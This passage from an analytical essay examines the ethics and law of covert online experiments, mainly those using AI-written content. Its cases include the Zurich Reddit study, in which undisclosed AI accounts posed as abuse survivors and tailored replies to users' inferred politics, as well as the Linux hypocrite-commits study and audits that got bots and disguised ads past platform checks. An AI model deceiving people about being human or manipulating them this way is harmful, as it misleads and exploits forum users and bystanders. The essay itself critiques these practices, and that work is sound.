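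The survey covered only four experiments, too few to show which features people minded. Its sample was also not representative of Americans, with more than twice as many liberals as conservatives. The original researchers had approved the descriptions for accuracy, but they may also have preferred wording that made their work sound reasonable. The awareness item combines asking for consent beforehand with disclosure afterwards, so it is unclear whether a good debriefing would satisfy the people who ranked that item highest. Averages also hide the people who strongly object, and they would be included in the experiment if consent were waived.

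No known survey covers covert experiments with AI-written text. Straub and colleagues found that people cared less about whether a researcher or an automated account delivered the treatment. This is only weak evidence that they wouldn't mind AI much, because automatically sending a fixed message is very different from letting a machine invent both the message and the persona behind it.

Researchers could find out whether people would object to a study without revealing its details. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report suggested asking people whether they accept the type of secrecy a study requires, an idea based on the work of the philosopher Sissela Bok. The Zurich researchers could have asked forum members whether they would generally allow deceptive posts for research, without revealing when the posts would appear or what they would be about. The reader suspected that most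 would have refused. If the reader was right, a board would have known before the first comment went up that most members objected.

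## How are harms to bystanders and communities counted?

The conditions for waiving consent protect an experiment's subjects, but most people who read an AI comment on a forum aren't subjects. On r/ChangeMyView, the Zurich researchers measured whether the original poster awarded a delta. Other members could also join the thread and spend hours arguing with the AI, and many more could read the exchange without posting, some of them months later.

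Groups that the AI impersonated, such as abuse survivors, can also be harmed. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, almost two-thirds of the archived comments appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% appealed to formal training or expertise. When an AI account writes "as a Black man" about Black Lives Matter, readers may take the comment as evidence of what Black men think. If they later learn of the deception, they have a reason to doubt real survivors who post.

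Moderators have to clean up after these studies. Alpert and Adams write that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, which left the forum's volunteers to deal with the other 13. A study that touches on an election may also affect voters who never saw it.

Nobody knows how many people read the Zurich comments, but suppose researchers post one AI comment in each of 1,500 threads and 500 people (an invented figure) read each thread. That makes 750,000 exposures, compared with 1,500 original posters. There would be fewer readers than exposures, since a regular member might read dozens of the threads. Most readers would be unharmed, but if one exposure in 10,000 seriously upset someone, there would be 75 such cases, and the researchers would probably never hear about any of them.

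An American ethics board can easily miss bystanders and communities because of how the Common Rule describes its job. The board must find that researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. It doesn't have to make a similar finding about anyone else. Yet the benefits include the importance of the knowledge, which mostly goes to the public, so a board counts benefits to the public but not risks to it.

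The rule instructs boards to set aside the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, but this covers only what people later do with the findings. It doesn't exclude harm that the experiment itself causes, such as when a planted comment misleads a reader or a mailing changes an election result. A board may consider that harm, but the rule doesn't require it to.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

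In August 2020, Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, and his student Qiushi Wu tested whether an attacker could sneak security holes into the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system that much of the world's computing depends on. Developers called maintainers review every proposed change, or patch, to the kernel. Lu and Wu used anonymous Gmail addresses to send them what they called hypocrite commits, patches that fixed a minor fault while quietly introducing a worse one.

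Three of the patches were flawed, and none of those entered the Linux kernel. IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference that had accepted the resulting paper, concluded that maintainers rejected them for various reasons, not necessarily because they noticed the planted bugs. It also found that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. According to the conference, maintainers accepted a fourth patch, which was valid, but the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that none of the four got past review.

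The researchers did not consult their ethics board until after the conference had accepted the paper. The conference's reviewers had rated it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. After the researchers tweeted the abstract in November 2020, several people objected, and the conference's chairs asked the researchers to go to the board. The board ruled that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

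That ruling is hard to defend. The researchers had sent maintainers deceptive emails and studied how they responded, which looks a lot like interacting with people to obtain information about them. The best argument for the ruling is that the study was about a review process rather than the reviewers. The board may not have understood the study, since IEEE S&P later found that the researchers had given it too little detail. Even so, in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim vice-president for research, stood by the board's role. He thought that university departments should oversee such experiments, though he agreed that the researchers should have asked for permission.

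In April 2021 the same group sent patches from a new project, which the university described as sincere but poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, assumed they were another trick and banned the whole university from contributing. On 21 April Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) announced in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* that their department had suspended the research. The researchers withdrew the paper before the conference could vote on whether to retract it.

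Most of the harm to bystanders came from the loss of trust. The maintainers felt they had to check everything the university had contributed, including work unrelated to the study. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the total as 435 contributions, or 145 for each flawed patch. Of these, 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing, so the effort wasn't entirely wasted. Most of the others were obsolete or already fixed. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers who had helped, and another commenter blamed Kroah-Hartman for creating so much of the work. But people whose job is to catch bad code will predictably stop trusting an institution that deliberately sends it to them.

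The researchers had foreseen the problem of consent but went ahead. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, Lu (2021) explained that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. He and his colleagues apologised for wasting the community's effort.

Some people doubted that wasted effort was a harm worth regulating. One LWN reader complained that critics were invoking the Nuremberg Code, which was written in response to medical atrocities, over a bad patch. The reader argued that, by the same logic, anyone who posted a trollish comment to see the reaction would need an ethics committee. One of the researchers who had complained to the conference replied that wasting people's time harms them if they haven't agreed to it. Willy Tarreau, answering a defender of the study on the kernel mailing list, pointed out that some reviewers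 do this work in their spare time in the evening.

The comparison with Nuremberg is overblown. A few wasted hours are a small harm to any one person, and a good enough study might justify them. But this study didn't have to impose them. IEEE S&P judged that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm.

### When subjects pass the harm on

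An experiment can also harm bystanders by changing how its subjects treat other people. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied with links to fact-checks to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The replies were polite and slightly tentative, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*. They came from bot accounts that looked human, were at least three months old and had at least 1,000 followers.

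The corrections slightly worsened what the corrected users retweeted over the next 24 hours. The quality of the news sources fell by about 1%, partisan slant rose by just over 1%, and the toxicity of the language rose by about 3%. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a public correction makes people think about social matters such as embarrassment rather than accuracy. He thinks people take care over their own tweets but retweet quickly.

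These are tiny effects over a single day. Still, the subjects' followers saw the worse retweets, and the researchers had not treated those followers and had no practical way to debrief them.

More recent evidence suggests that any such backlash is limited. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after one of their posts received a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate together. They found no overall change in how much people posted or in how many of their posts were misleading. However, the quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand posted 10.2% more afterwards, with weaker signs that they also produced more misleading posts.

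This doesn't overturn the 2021 result, because Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, whereas the earlier effect appeared only in retweets. A note attached by the platform may also upset people less than a reply from a stranger, and the study used matched comparisons rather than random assignment. Public corrections probably have little effect on most people and provoke a few of the worst offenders. Researchers who plan to send AI-written replies to such people should therefore track what their subjects share afterwards, and decide in advance how much worse it can get before they stop.

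### Could an experiment change who wins an election?

In October 2014, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth sent a leaflet to about 100,000 Montana voters ahead of an election for two state supreme court justices. Montana keeps party labels out of these elections. The leaflet placed the candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney for comparison, and it carried the state seal, so it looked like an official voter guide. The researchers were testing whether the information would affect voting. Dartmouth's ethics board had approved the study. Both universities apologised to the state's voters, and Montana's campaign regulator later found the mailing broke disclosure rules.

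One defence of the experiment was that nonpartisan elections are bad for democracy anyway, so undermining one did no harm. EVIC, an election research centre at Reed College, rejected this, arguing that researchers should respect the values of the people they study, even values they don't share. It also objected that the experiment might alter the election it studied, when researchers should disturb what they measure as little as possible.

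Researchers can work out beforehand how much an experiment could alter an election. Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, does this with a worst-case bound. She ignores how many votes a message is likely to change, because a small average effect can hide large effects in particular places, and asks how many it could change if everyone reacted in the most damaging way. She calls the answer the maximum aggregate electoral impact, or MAEI. If the share of likely supporters of the leading candidate is the same in every treated group, her formula simplifies to:

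MAEI = max(p, 1 − p) × T ÷ N

T is the number of voters whose treatment the experiment changes, N is the number of registered voters in the district, and p is the share of the T voters who would have backed the leading candidate without the experiment. Researchers who don't know p can set it to 1, which gives the widest bound.

Suppose a team messages 1,000 people in a district with 100,000 registered voters. In the worst case, all 1,000 would have voted for the leader but switch to the runner-up. The MAEI is 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1%. But the leader loses 1,000 votes and the runner-up gains 1,000, so the margin shrinks by 2,000, or 2% of registered voters. This is why Slough compares the margin with twice the MAEI. If only half of the 1,000 had supported the leader, the margin could shrink by at most 1,000.

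Under her rule, researchers run the experiment only if a forecast gives at least a 95% chance that the winning margin will be more than twice the MAEI. In this example, the team would need to be at least 95% sure that the winner would win by more than 2,000 votes.

The Montana mailing would have failed this test badly. With 100,000 recipients, the worst case is a 200,000-vote shift in the margin, and fewer than 400,000 Montanans voted that year. Even on the formula's most lenient assumption, that half the recipients would have backed the leader, the possible shift is 100,000 votes. When the researchers mailed the leaflet, they could not have ruled out changing the result, although it almost certainly moved far fewer votes and both sitting justices won.

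The formula holds only if a message affects no one except the people who receive it. If it might also sway others in their household or village, researchers have to count everyone there. If it could reach every voter in the district, no contested election passes the test. This is a problem for public AI comments, since anyone can read them. Members of r/ChangeMyView are spread over so many electorates that the risk to any one election was probably small. The AI-written comment about rent control on a town forum is more worrying if the town is about to vote on rent control. If 400 of the town's 8,000 registered voters read it, the worst case is a change of 800 votes in the margin, or 10% of the electorate, even if no reader repeats the argument to a neighbour.

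If a campaign or company would have contacted voters anyway, Slough holds the researchers responsible only for the voters whose treatment changed because of the random assignment, including those who missed a message they would otherwise have received. She puts Facebook's 2010 voting experiment in this category. If Facebook would have shown everyone the version with friends' pictures, the people to count are the 1.2 million in the two comparison groups, rather than the 60 million who saw the pictures.

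When Slough simulated the rule on Colorado's 2018 elections, it excluded any experiment in 33 of 65 state house districts and two of seven congressional districts, because the races were too close to call. That would leave researchers with safe seats, where voters may behave differently. Still, researchers usually do no such calculation. Of the 129 preregistered election experiments Slough examined, only two discussed the possibility of changing the result.

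### Guidelines that count third parties

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. It asks researchers to consider "secondary stakeholders", people who aren't subjects but may have a right to decide what happens to them. The IEEE S&P conference's committee used the report to judge the Minnesota study. The committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders. It could therefore reach a verdict without settling the human-subjects question, which had decided the matter for the university's board. The report's weakness is that it is only guidance, and in this case the committee applied it months after the maintainers had read the patches.

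The American Political Science Association's 2020 principles are more specific about elections. As Slough quotes them, a study poses minimal social risk if it is "not done at a scale liable to alter electoral outcomes". Researchers have to work out that scale themselves, and Slough's formula gives them a way to do it. The principles also usually exempt studies of what other organisations do. Slough thinks this is too generous, because random assignment can move a campaign's effort from one race to another and so change who wins.

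Medical research has dealt with risks to bystanders for longer, because infections spread. In some trials of possible HIV cures, patients stop taking the drugs that suppress the virus, which puts their sexual partners at risk. In 2017 an ethics panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health advised that it was too early to infect volunteers with Zika deliberately, partly because they might pass the virus to partners and harm a pregnancy. That is a precedent for delaying a study to protect people who aren't in it. But doctors have an advantage over researchers who release AI output, because they can estimate how often a virus spreads and keep volunteers in isolation until it clears.

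Linux developers use a simpler rule that doesn't require anyone to estimate harm. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* let researchers freely study public code and mailing lists, but forbid experiments on developers without full disclosure and each developer's explicit agreement. This would rule out another hypocrite commits study, but also a test of whether maintainers notice malicious patches when they aren't expecting any, which is worth knowing.

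### Is community harm too vague to regulate?

Critics of these approaches can fairly object that almost anything might count as harm to a community. It is often unclear who belongs to the community, who speaks for it, or how a board should weigh a loss of trust against a gain in knowledge. A vague standard would also be easy to abuse. Officials could complain that a study of bribery harms their town, or moderators that an audit of their bias harms their forum. A rule that covers only research subjects is narrow, but researchers can predict how a board will apply it.

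The objection is strongest for harms spread across many people. Nobody seems to have measured whether members of r/ChangeMyView trust one another less since the experiment. Even if they do, the cause could be the general increase in AI text.

But much of the harm in these cases is concrete. The Linux developers could count the contributions they had to check again. Mosleh and colleagues could measure what their subjects retweeted, and the Montana researchers could have calculated a worst case before mailing anything. Boards already work with a standard as loose as "minimal risk". *EGAP Committee Memo on the Report of the APSA Ad-Hoc Committee* (Nickerson, Platas and colleagues, 2020) responded to the political scientists' proposed principles on behalf of a network of field experimenters, and about half of it is about practical tools. Offering such tools seems the right response to a vague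 principle that people broadly accept.

A board could start by asking researchers who else will see the material, roughly how many people will see it, who will have to clean up, and how the team would notice if things went wrong. It can ask these questions without a theory of community. To avoid protecting corrupt officials or biased moderators, it can refuse to count the embarrassment of being accurately exposed as a harm.

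Deciding who can speak for the people affected is harder. A forum has moderators who can give community permission, but the voters of Montana have nobody in that role. Good Authority's *Ethics and research in comparative politics*, an essay on the Montana case, mentions the bioethicist Barbara Koenig's proposal that a representative body of citizens could sometimes consent for everyone. Such a panel would be slow and expensive for a study of forum comments, but a modest precaution for a mailing to 100,000 voters just before an election. A panel of Montanans would probably have asked about the mailing's use of the state seal.

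## What do platform rules forbid, and may auditors break them?

Most online communities have no panel that can consent for them, but their rules are the clearest record of what members expect of one another. Almost every covert test of AI output breaks at least one of these rules. How serious the breach is depends on who wrote the rule and whom it protects.

### Site rules and community rules

Everyone with an account on a platform agrees to its site-wide terms. On Reddit, each forum, or subreddit, adds its own rules. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing to California's attorney general, compares this arrangement to a democracy. Volunteer moderators write and enforce the local rules, mostly without involving the company, while the company's Content Policy applies across the site.

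A study can comply with Reddit's own rules and still break those of a community on the site. Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has displayed an app label on the profiles of accounts that use automation. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that communities may still set their own standards for AI-generated content, so a properly labelled bot could still break the rules of a forum that bans AI text. *AI Rules?* (2024), a study of more than 300,000 subreddits, found that the number with rules about AI had more than doubled in about a year, though most still had none.

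The Zurich experiment broke both Reddit's rules and the subreddit's, according to Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee. In a statement quoted by 404 Media at the time, Lee said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the project, which contradicts Social Media Today's later report that Reddit approved it. According to Ho (2025), r/ChangeMyView barred undisclosed AI content and bots, so openly labelled AI comments might have been acceptable there if the researchers had asked.

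Reddit's new labels would make the award experiment by Oda and colleagues hard to repeat. Reddit would now expect even their human-looking account to carry the label, because software ran it. The company may also ask any account that seems automated to confirm that a person runs it. The Next Web (2026) adds that outside developers must move their apps to Reddit's own Developer Platform, which should give the company more control over who can run a bot.

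On Wikipedia, volunteers write most of the rules. Bot operators need approval before they start, and in March 2026 English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia. Unusually, Wikipedia also has a policy on experiments. Researchers may not disrupt the community or damage articles, even temporarily, and they should discuss any potentially controversial project with other editors before starting, which comes close to requiring community permission.

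### Bots, labels and false identities

The table covers the rules most likely to affect a test of AI output.

| Platform | Automated accounts | AI-made content | False identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Must carry an app label | Each community decides | No misleading impersonation |
| X | Must carry a label and name their operator | AI reply bots need X's written approval | Bots may not pose as humans |
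| Meta | Must use authorised routes or face questions | Realistic video and audio need a label | Accounts may not deceive people about who is behind them |
| TikTok | May not write fake comments or reviews | Realistic images, video and audio need a label | No fake people or organisations meant to mislead |
| Wikipedia | Need approval before they run | Barred from articles, with narrow exceptions | Editors may not use extra accounts to mislead |

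X's rules are the most detailed. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow a bot to reply to people only if they have first asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it. Developers may not send automated replies based on keyword searches alone. The *Restricted use cases* page also requires explicit consent before any automated reply. These requirements still apply to approved AI reply bots.

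These rules would now stop the Polish counterspeech experiment that Podolak and colleagues ran in 2023, because their bot, although it identified itself, replied to people who hadn't asked to hear from it. The disguised accounts that Bär and colleagues used would be a more serious violation, since X's ban on deceptive bots covers any software-run account that passes for a person. A researcher can still run a labelled account that publishes AI-written posts on its own page without mentioning anyone. That design is fairly harmless, but researchers can't use it to measure how a particular stranger reacts to a reply.

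X also forbids developers from inferring a user's ethnicity or political beliefs, which would rule out the profiling in the Zurich experiment. Aggregate analysis may be allowed if the researchers store nothing that could identify anyone. X's guidance mentions academic research and research under European law only in connection with data.

A good motive does not excuse breaking Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which the company enforces regardless of an account's content or ideology. The policy covers any inauthentic account that deceives users about the identity of the person or group it represents. Most of the text concerns networks of accounts, so a single invented persona may be a lower enforcement priority, but it is hard to read the rule as permitting one.

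TikTok's labelling rule doesn't cover AI-written comments, which matters for persuasion studies. The guidelines attached to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) define AI-generated content as images, video or audio. Someone who posts AI-written comments could still break the separate bans on fake comments from bots and on invented people. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, which tracks changes to the guidelines, shows that TikTok still required labels on realistic AI-generated scenes and people in September 2026.

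An audit of AI labels has to break the rules that require them. To find out whether TikTok recognises an AI-made video of a flood, an auditor has to upload one without the required label.

### The model provider's terms

Researchers who write comments with a commercial model also accept the model provider's terms. The Zurich researchers name OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 in their draft. While their accounts were active, OpenAI prohibited false online engagement, such as fake comments and reviews, and required developers to tell people they were talking to an AI unless this was obvious. Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to convince people that they were communicating with a human. Meta's licence for Llama forbade both fake engagement and presenting the model's output as human-written. The experiment seems to have broken all three companies'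 rules as well as Reddit's.

Providers can't easily enforce these rules. When a customer requests a persuasive reply, OpenAI sees something much like a request for help with an argument. It doesn't see where the customer posts the reply. Meta sees even less, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers. Still, an ethics board can use a provider's policy as a simple check, before a study begins, on whether the company has agreed to this use.

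### What can a breach lead to?

Platforms mostly punish breaches by restricting or banning accounts, and they don't need a court's permission. X may permanently suspend anyone who controls its website with a script instead of using its official interface for developers. TikTok gives strikes that expire after 90 days, but it may ban an account for deceptive impersonation. Meta may also disable other accounts belonging to the same person or organisation under its *Account Integrity* policy, so a university laboratory that lost a test account could lose its real ones too.

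A company can also sue for breach of contract, as Reddit hinted it might after the Zurich experiment. LinkedIn sued hiQ, a data company that had collected information from LinkedIn members' public profiles. In 2022 a federal court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. Critics who publish research are in a stronger position. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech.

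Researchers in the United States have worried most about criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors could once argue that a person who broke a website's terms had no authorisation to use it. Under that reading, making a fake profile might have been a federal crime.

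In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination challenged that reading. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the act. Since the research was therefore lawful, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

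The Supreme Court narrowed the act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, though not for that purpose. The court held by six votes to three that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files or folders, but not when they use information they may already reach for a bad motive. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", but left open in a footnote whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

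On this reading, someone who opens an ordinary account and posts an AI-written comment has probably not committed a federal computer crime. The risk grows if the researcher returns after the platform objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the act when it kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it in a letter to stop. The Department of Justice reduced the risk somewhat in 2022 by announcing that it would not prosecute people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites against the sites' terms. That policy doesn't affect private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw it.

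### Why auditors claim an exception

If platforms could enforce all their terms against everyone, they could forbid the tests most likely to embarrass them. TikTok bars people from reverse engineering its algorithms or collecting data with bots unless they have its written permission. X forbids developers from comparing its performance with its competitors'. An auditor can ask for permission, but then the company being tested chooses the auditor and learns when the test will happen. Condom-Tibau and colleagues also argue that a few companies deciding case by case could never meet the worldwide demand for experiments, even if they wanted to.

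Platforms have used their terms against researchers whose methods were much less intrusive than a covert experiment. The Ad Observatory at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The volunteers consented, and the researchers posted nothing. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and accused them of collecting data without authorisation. It also suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission had forced it to act, until a senior official at the commission publicly rejected that explanation.

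American civil rights groups have set a good precedent for auditors who lie. They have long sent Black and white testers to ask about the same flat, although neither wants to rent it. Landlords who discriminate don't admit it when asked, so the lie is necessary. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no vacancies. The academics in *Sandvig* wanted to run similar tests on job sites.

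In a housing test, though, the testers lie to the business they suspect. On a forum, the people who read and answer an AI comment are other users, who didn't make the platform's rules, aren't suspected of anything, and didn't choose to host the test. After the Zurich experiment, Retraction Watch reported that Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people would still trust that they weren't engaging with bots, and whether the forum could serve its mission if they didn't.

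This reply is strong against most persuasion experiments but much weaker against audits. Rules against scraping or reverse engineering mainly protect the company, although scraping can also threaten users' privacy. Auditors therefore have a reasonable claim to break these rules when the public has an interest in the result and they handle the data carefully. They need a much better reason to break rules against fake people, which mainly protect users, and they can often avoid doing so by designing the audit so that hardly anyone sees the material.

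### How audits have limited exposure

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested how platforms review advertisements while exposing almost no one to them. Before the US election of November 2024, it submitted eight advertisements to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, containing either false claims about voting or threats against election officials. It disguised some words by replacing letters with numbers and symbols. TikTok approved four of the eight, although it bans political advertising, and Facebook approved one. YouTube also approved four, but wouldn't run any of them until the advertiser provided identification. Global Witness withdrew the advertisements before they could appear, so probably only the companies' reviewers saw them.

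Eight advertisements are too few to rank the platforms, and the companies might have caught more of them at a later stage. The test also measured how platforms check paid advertisements, which may not resemble how they check ordinary posts. But TikTok's approvals showed that its first check failed, and Global Witness discovered this without showing the public any falsehoods. Even this design may break a platform's rules. The advertising section of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy forbids advertisers from using inauthentic accounts to deceive the company about their identity or purpose. An auditor would violate it by inventing a business to submit the advertisements, but might not if they used a real name.

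For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tried to launch bots on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, Threads, TikTok and X. They used Selenium, which automates a web browser, and OpenAI models that could generate text and images. Each bot only had to publish a harmless "test" post, and all eight platforms let one through. Meta's platforms were the hardest to post on, and the company suspended three accounts before the fourth attempt succeeded. TikTok slowed the researchers down with puzzles designed to tell humans from machines, while Reddit, Mastodon and X barely hindered them.

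Anyone who saw one of those posts lost a second or two and wasn't misled about anything important. The researchers had deactivated the accounts by the time they published. The Notre Dame test showed that bots could get onto the platforms, but it gives less evidence than the press coverage implied, and little about how long a bot that posted often would last. A new account that posts once gives a platform little to detect, and companies also look for suspicious patterns of activity over weeks. Reddit says it eventually caught most of the Zurich accounts.

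Indicator needed more realistic material for its 2025 audit of AI labels, because it wanted to know whether the platforms recognised convincing images and videos. It would have learned little from posting the word "test". If it divided its 516 posts evenly among the five platforms, each received about 103. At the overall labelling rate of about a third, the margin of error for each platform would be about nine percentage points. With ten posts each, it would have been about 29 points, so the audit was not much larger than it had to be.

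It is unclear how many people saw the posts. Auditors can keep the number low by using accounts without followers, choosing harmless subjects and deleting each post once they have checked it for a label. TikTok uses metadata to recognise some AI-made content from elsewhere, and that check shouldn't need an audience. But TikTok also sends videos with many views to human moderators. An audit whose posts get almost no views could miss this second check and make the platform look worse than it is. An auditor could first test hundreds of posts with almost no audience, then release a few harmless ones more widely.

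Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran their experiment on US state legislators instead of a platform, and it made some work for them. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) describes how the two researchers sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the rest. The emails appeared to come from ordinary citizens and argued for positions on six issues, including gun control and health policy. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails about as often as the students' on three issues, and less often on the other three, by about two percentage points on average.

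This mattered in 2020, when few politicians had heard of GPT-3, because it suggested that one person could cheaply imitate a wave of public concern. But a reply doesn't prove that anyone was fooled, since many offices answer almost every letter with a standard message. If somebody spent two minutes on each email, the experiment took up about 1,080 hours of work in legislators' offices, and real constituents may have waited longer for answers. The legislators didn't know they were helping with research.

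Reading letters from the public is part of a legislator's job, and the public has a legitimate interest in how well legislators do it. That makes the deception easier to defend than deceiving a forum member who has just described an assault. Sending more than four emails per legislator is harder to defend. Kreps and Kriner needed a large sample to detect a difference of two points, especially on each issue separately, but anyone planning a similar study should ask whether such a small difference is worth so much of other people's time. Legislative staff could also agree to sort a mixture of human and AI letters. This would test whether they can tell the difference without imposing on anyone, though it wouldn't measure how often they reply.

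### Should auditors have a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a promise that people who meet certain conditions won't face a lawsuit or other penalty. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to add one for journalists and researchers to its terms. It would have let them collect public data automatically and create temporary research accounts, as long as they protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt it.

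US senators included a similar idea in their 2021 draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The draft would have shielded researchers and journalists from civil claims and criminal charges. Those who used research accounts would have had to take reasonable measures to avoid misleading other users, and their projects could not have seriously burdened the platform's systems. Congress has not passed the act.

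The condition about misleading users is about as strict as it should be. Global Witness would have met it easily, and the Notre Dame team almost certainly would have. The Zurich researchers couldn't have, because their experiment depended on misleading users. Indicator's case is less clear because an unlabelled synthetic picture can fool people who come across it, but choosing subjects carefully and deleting the pictures quickly would probably count as reasonable measures.

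In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith. This would help a researcher who prompts a model to write propaganda in private, but it wouldn't give them any right to post the propaganda on Reddit, because an AI company can waive only its own rules.

The main objection to safe harbours is that dishonest people will claim them. A marketing firm could call its bots an audit, and a company building a facial recognition database could call its scraping research. Platforms would then have to decide who is genuine, which they already do badly. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to register a sealed plan with an independent body before they start. The plan would list the accounts, the number of posts and the deletion date, so the auditor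 could later prove good faith without having warned the platform. Registration would also discourage anyone from relabelling a failed marketing campaign as an audit.

### What Article 40 gives researchers

The European Union has gone further than the United States, but only for research that observes platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vetted researchers can request internal data through a national regulator to study risks such as threats to elections or people's health. To be vetted, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions, including some at nonprofits, can get data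 that is already public on the platform.

The vetting process began in October 2025. Under the Commission's detailed rules, the data researchers may request can include the results of a platform's own A/B tests. This might let outsiders examine experiments like TikTok's without running any themselves.

Article 40 also limits what platforms can write into their terms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including prohibiting researchers from independently collecting public data. The article therefore gives eligible researchers a partial safe harbour for collecting such data.

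Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers access to data and gives nobody a right to post on a platform. A researcher can't use it to demand that X host an AI account, exempt a test from its bot rules or change what users see. The Zurich researchers couldn't have relied on it in any case, because the European Commission had not designated Reddit as a very large online platform when they ran their experiment.

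Access to a platform's data can replace some live tests but not audits of AI labels, because the platform's records don't show which unlabelled posts came from an AI.

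## Which laws govern undisclosed AI content used in research?

Laws on AI systems, personal data and consumer protection might forbid researchers to post undisclosed AI content. These laws differ a lot between Europe and the United States.

Suppose a team at a university in Berlin opens an account under an invented human name on a large public forum. The team's software finds political posts and estimates each poster's politics and ethnicity from their earlier posts. A commercial language model then writes a tailored reply, which the software posts without mentioning AI. Some of the posters live in Berlin and others in Los Angeles. The researchers record who changes their mind, and their only aim is to publish a paper.

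The EU's AI Act probably exempts this study, though lawyers could dispute that. Data protection law is a much bigger obstacle. California's bot law probably wouldn't apply unless the team wanted to sway a vote.

### The AI Act's exclusions for research

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of its rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the exclusions for research remain.

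Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" them and put them to use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system is marketed or put into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't use it to try out an unfinished chatbot on the public.

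That limit applies only to Article 2(8), and the Berlin team would rely on Article 2(6). The Act also defines real-world testing narrowly, as a temporary trial that gathers data and checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The Berlin team is studying people and isn't checking whether its software meets those requirements.

The European Commission seems to read Article 2(6) generously. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of researchers who build a talking AI system to test whether people can tell it from a human. These researchers don't have to disclose that it is AI. Its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) likewise permit research into how people respond to deceptive AI. Neither example specifies whether the people have agreed to take part, or whether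 they are in a laboratory or on a forum.

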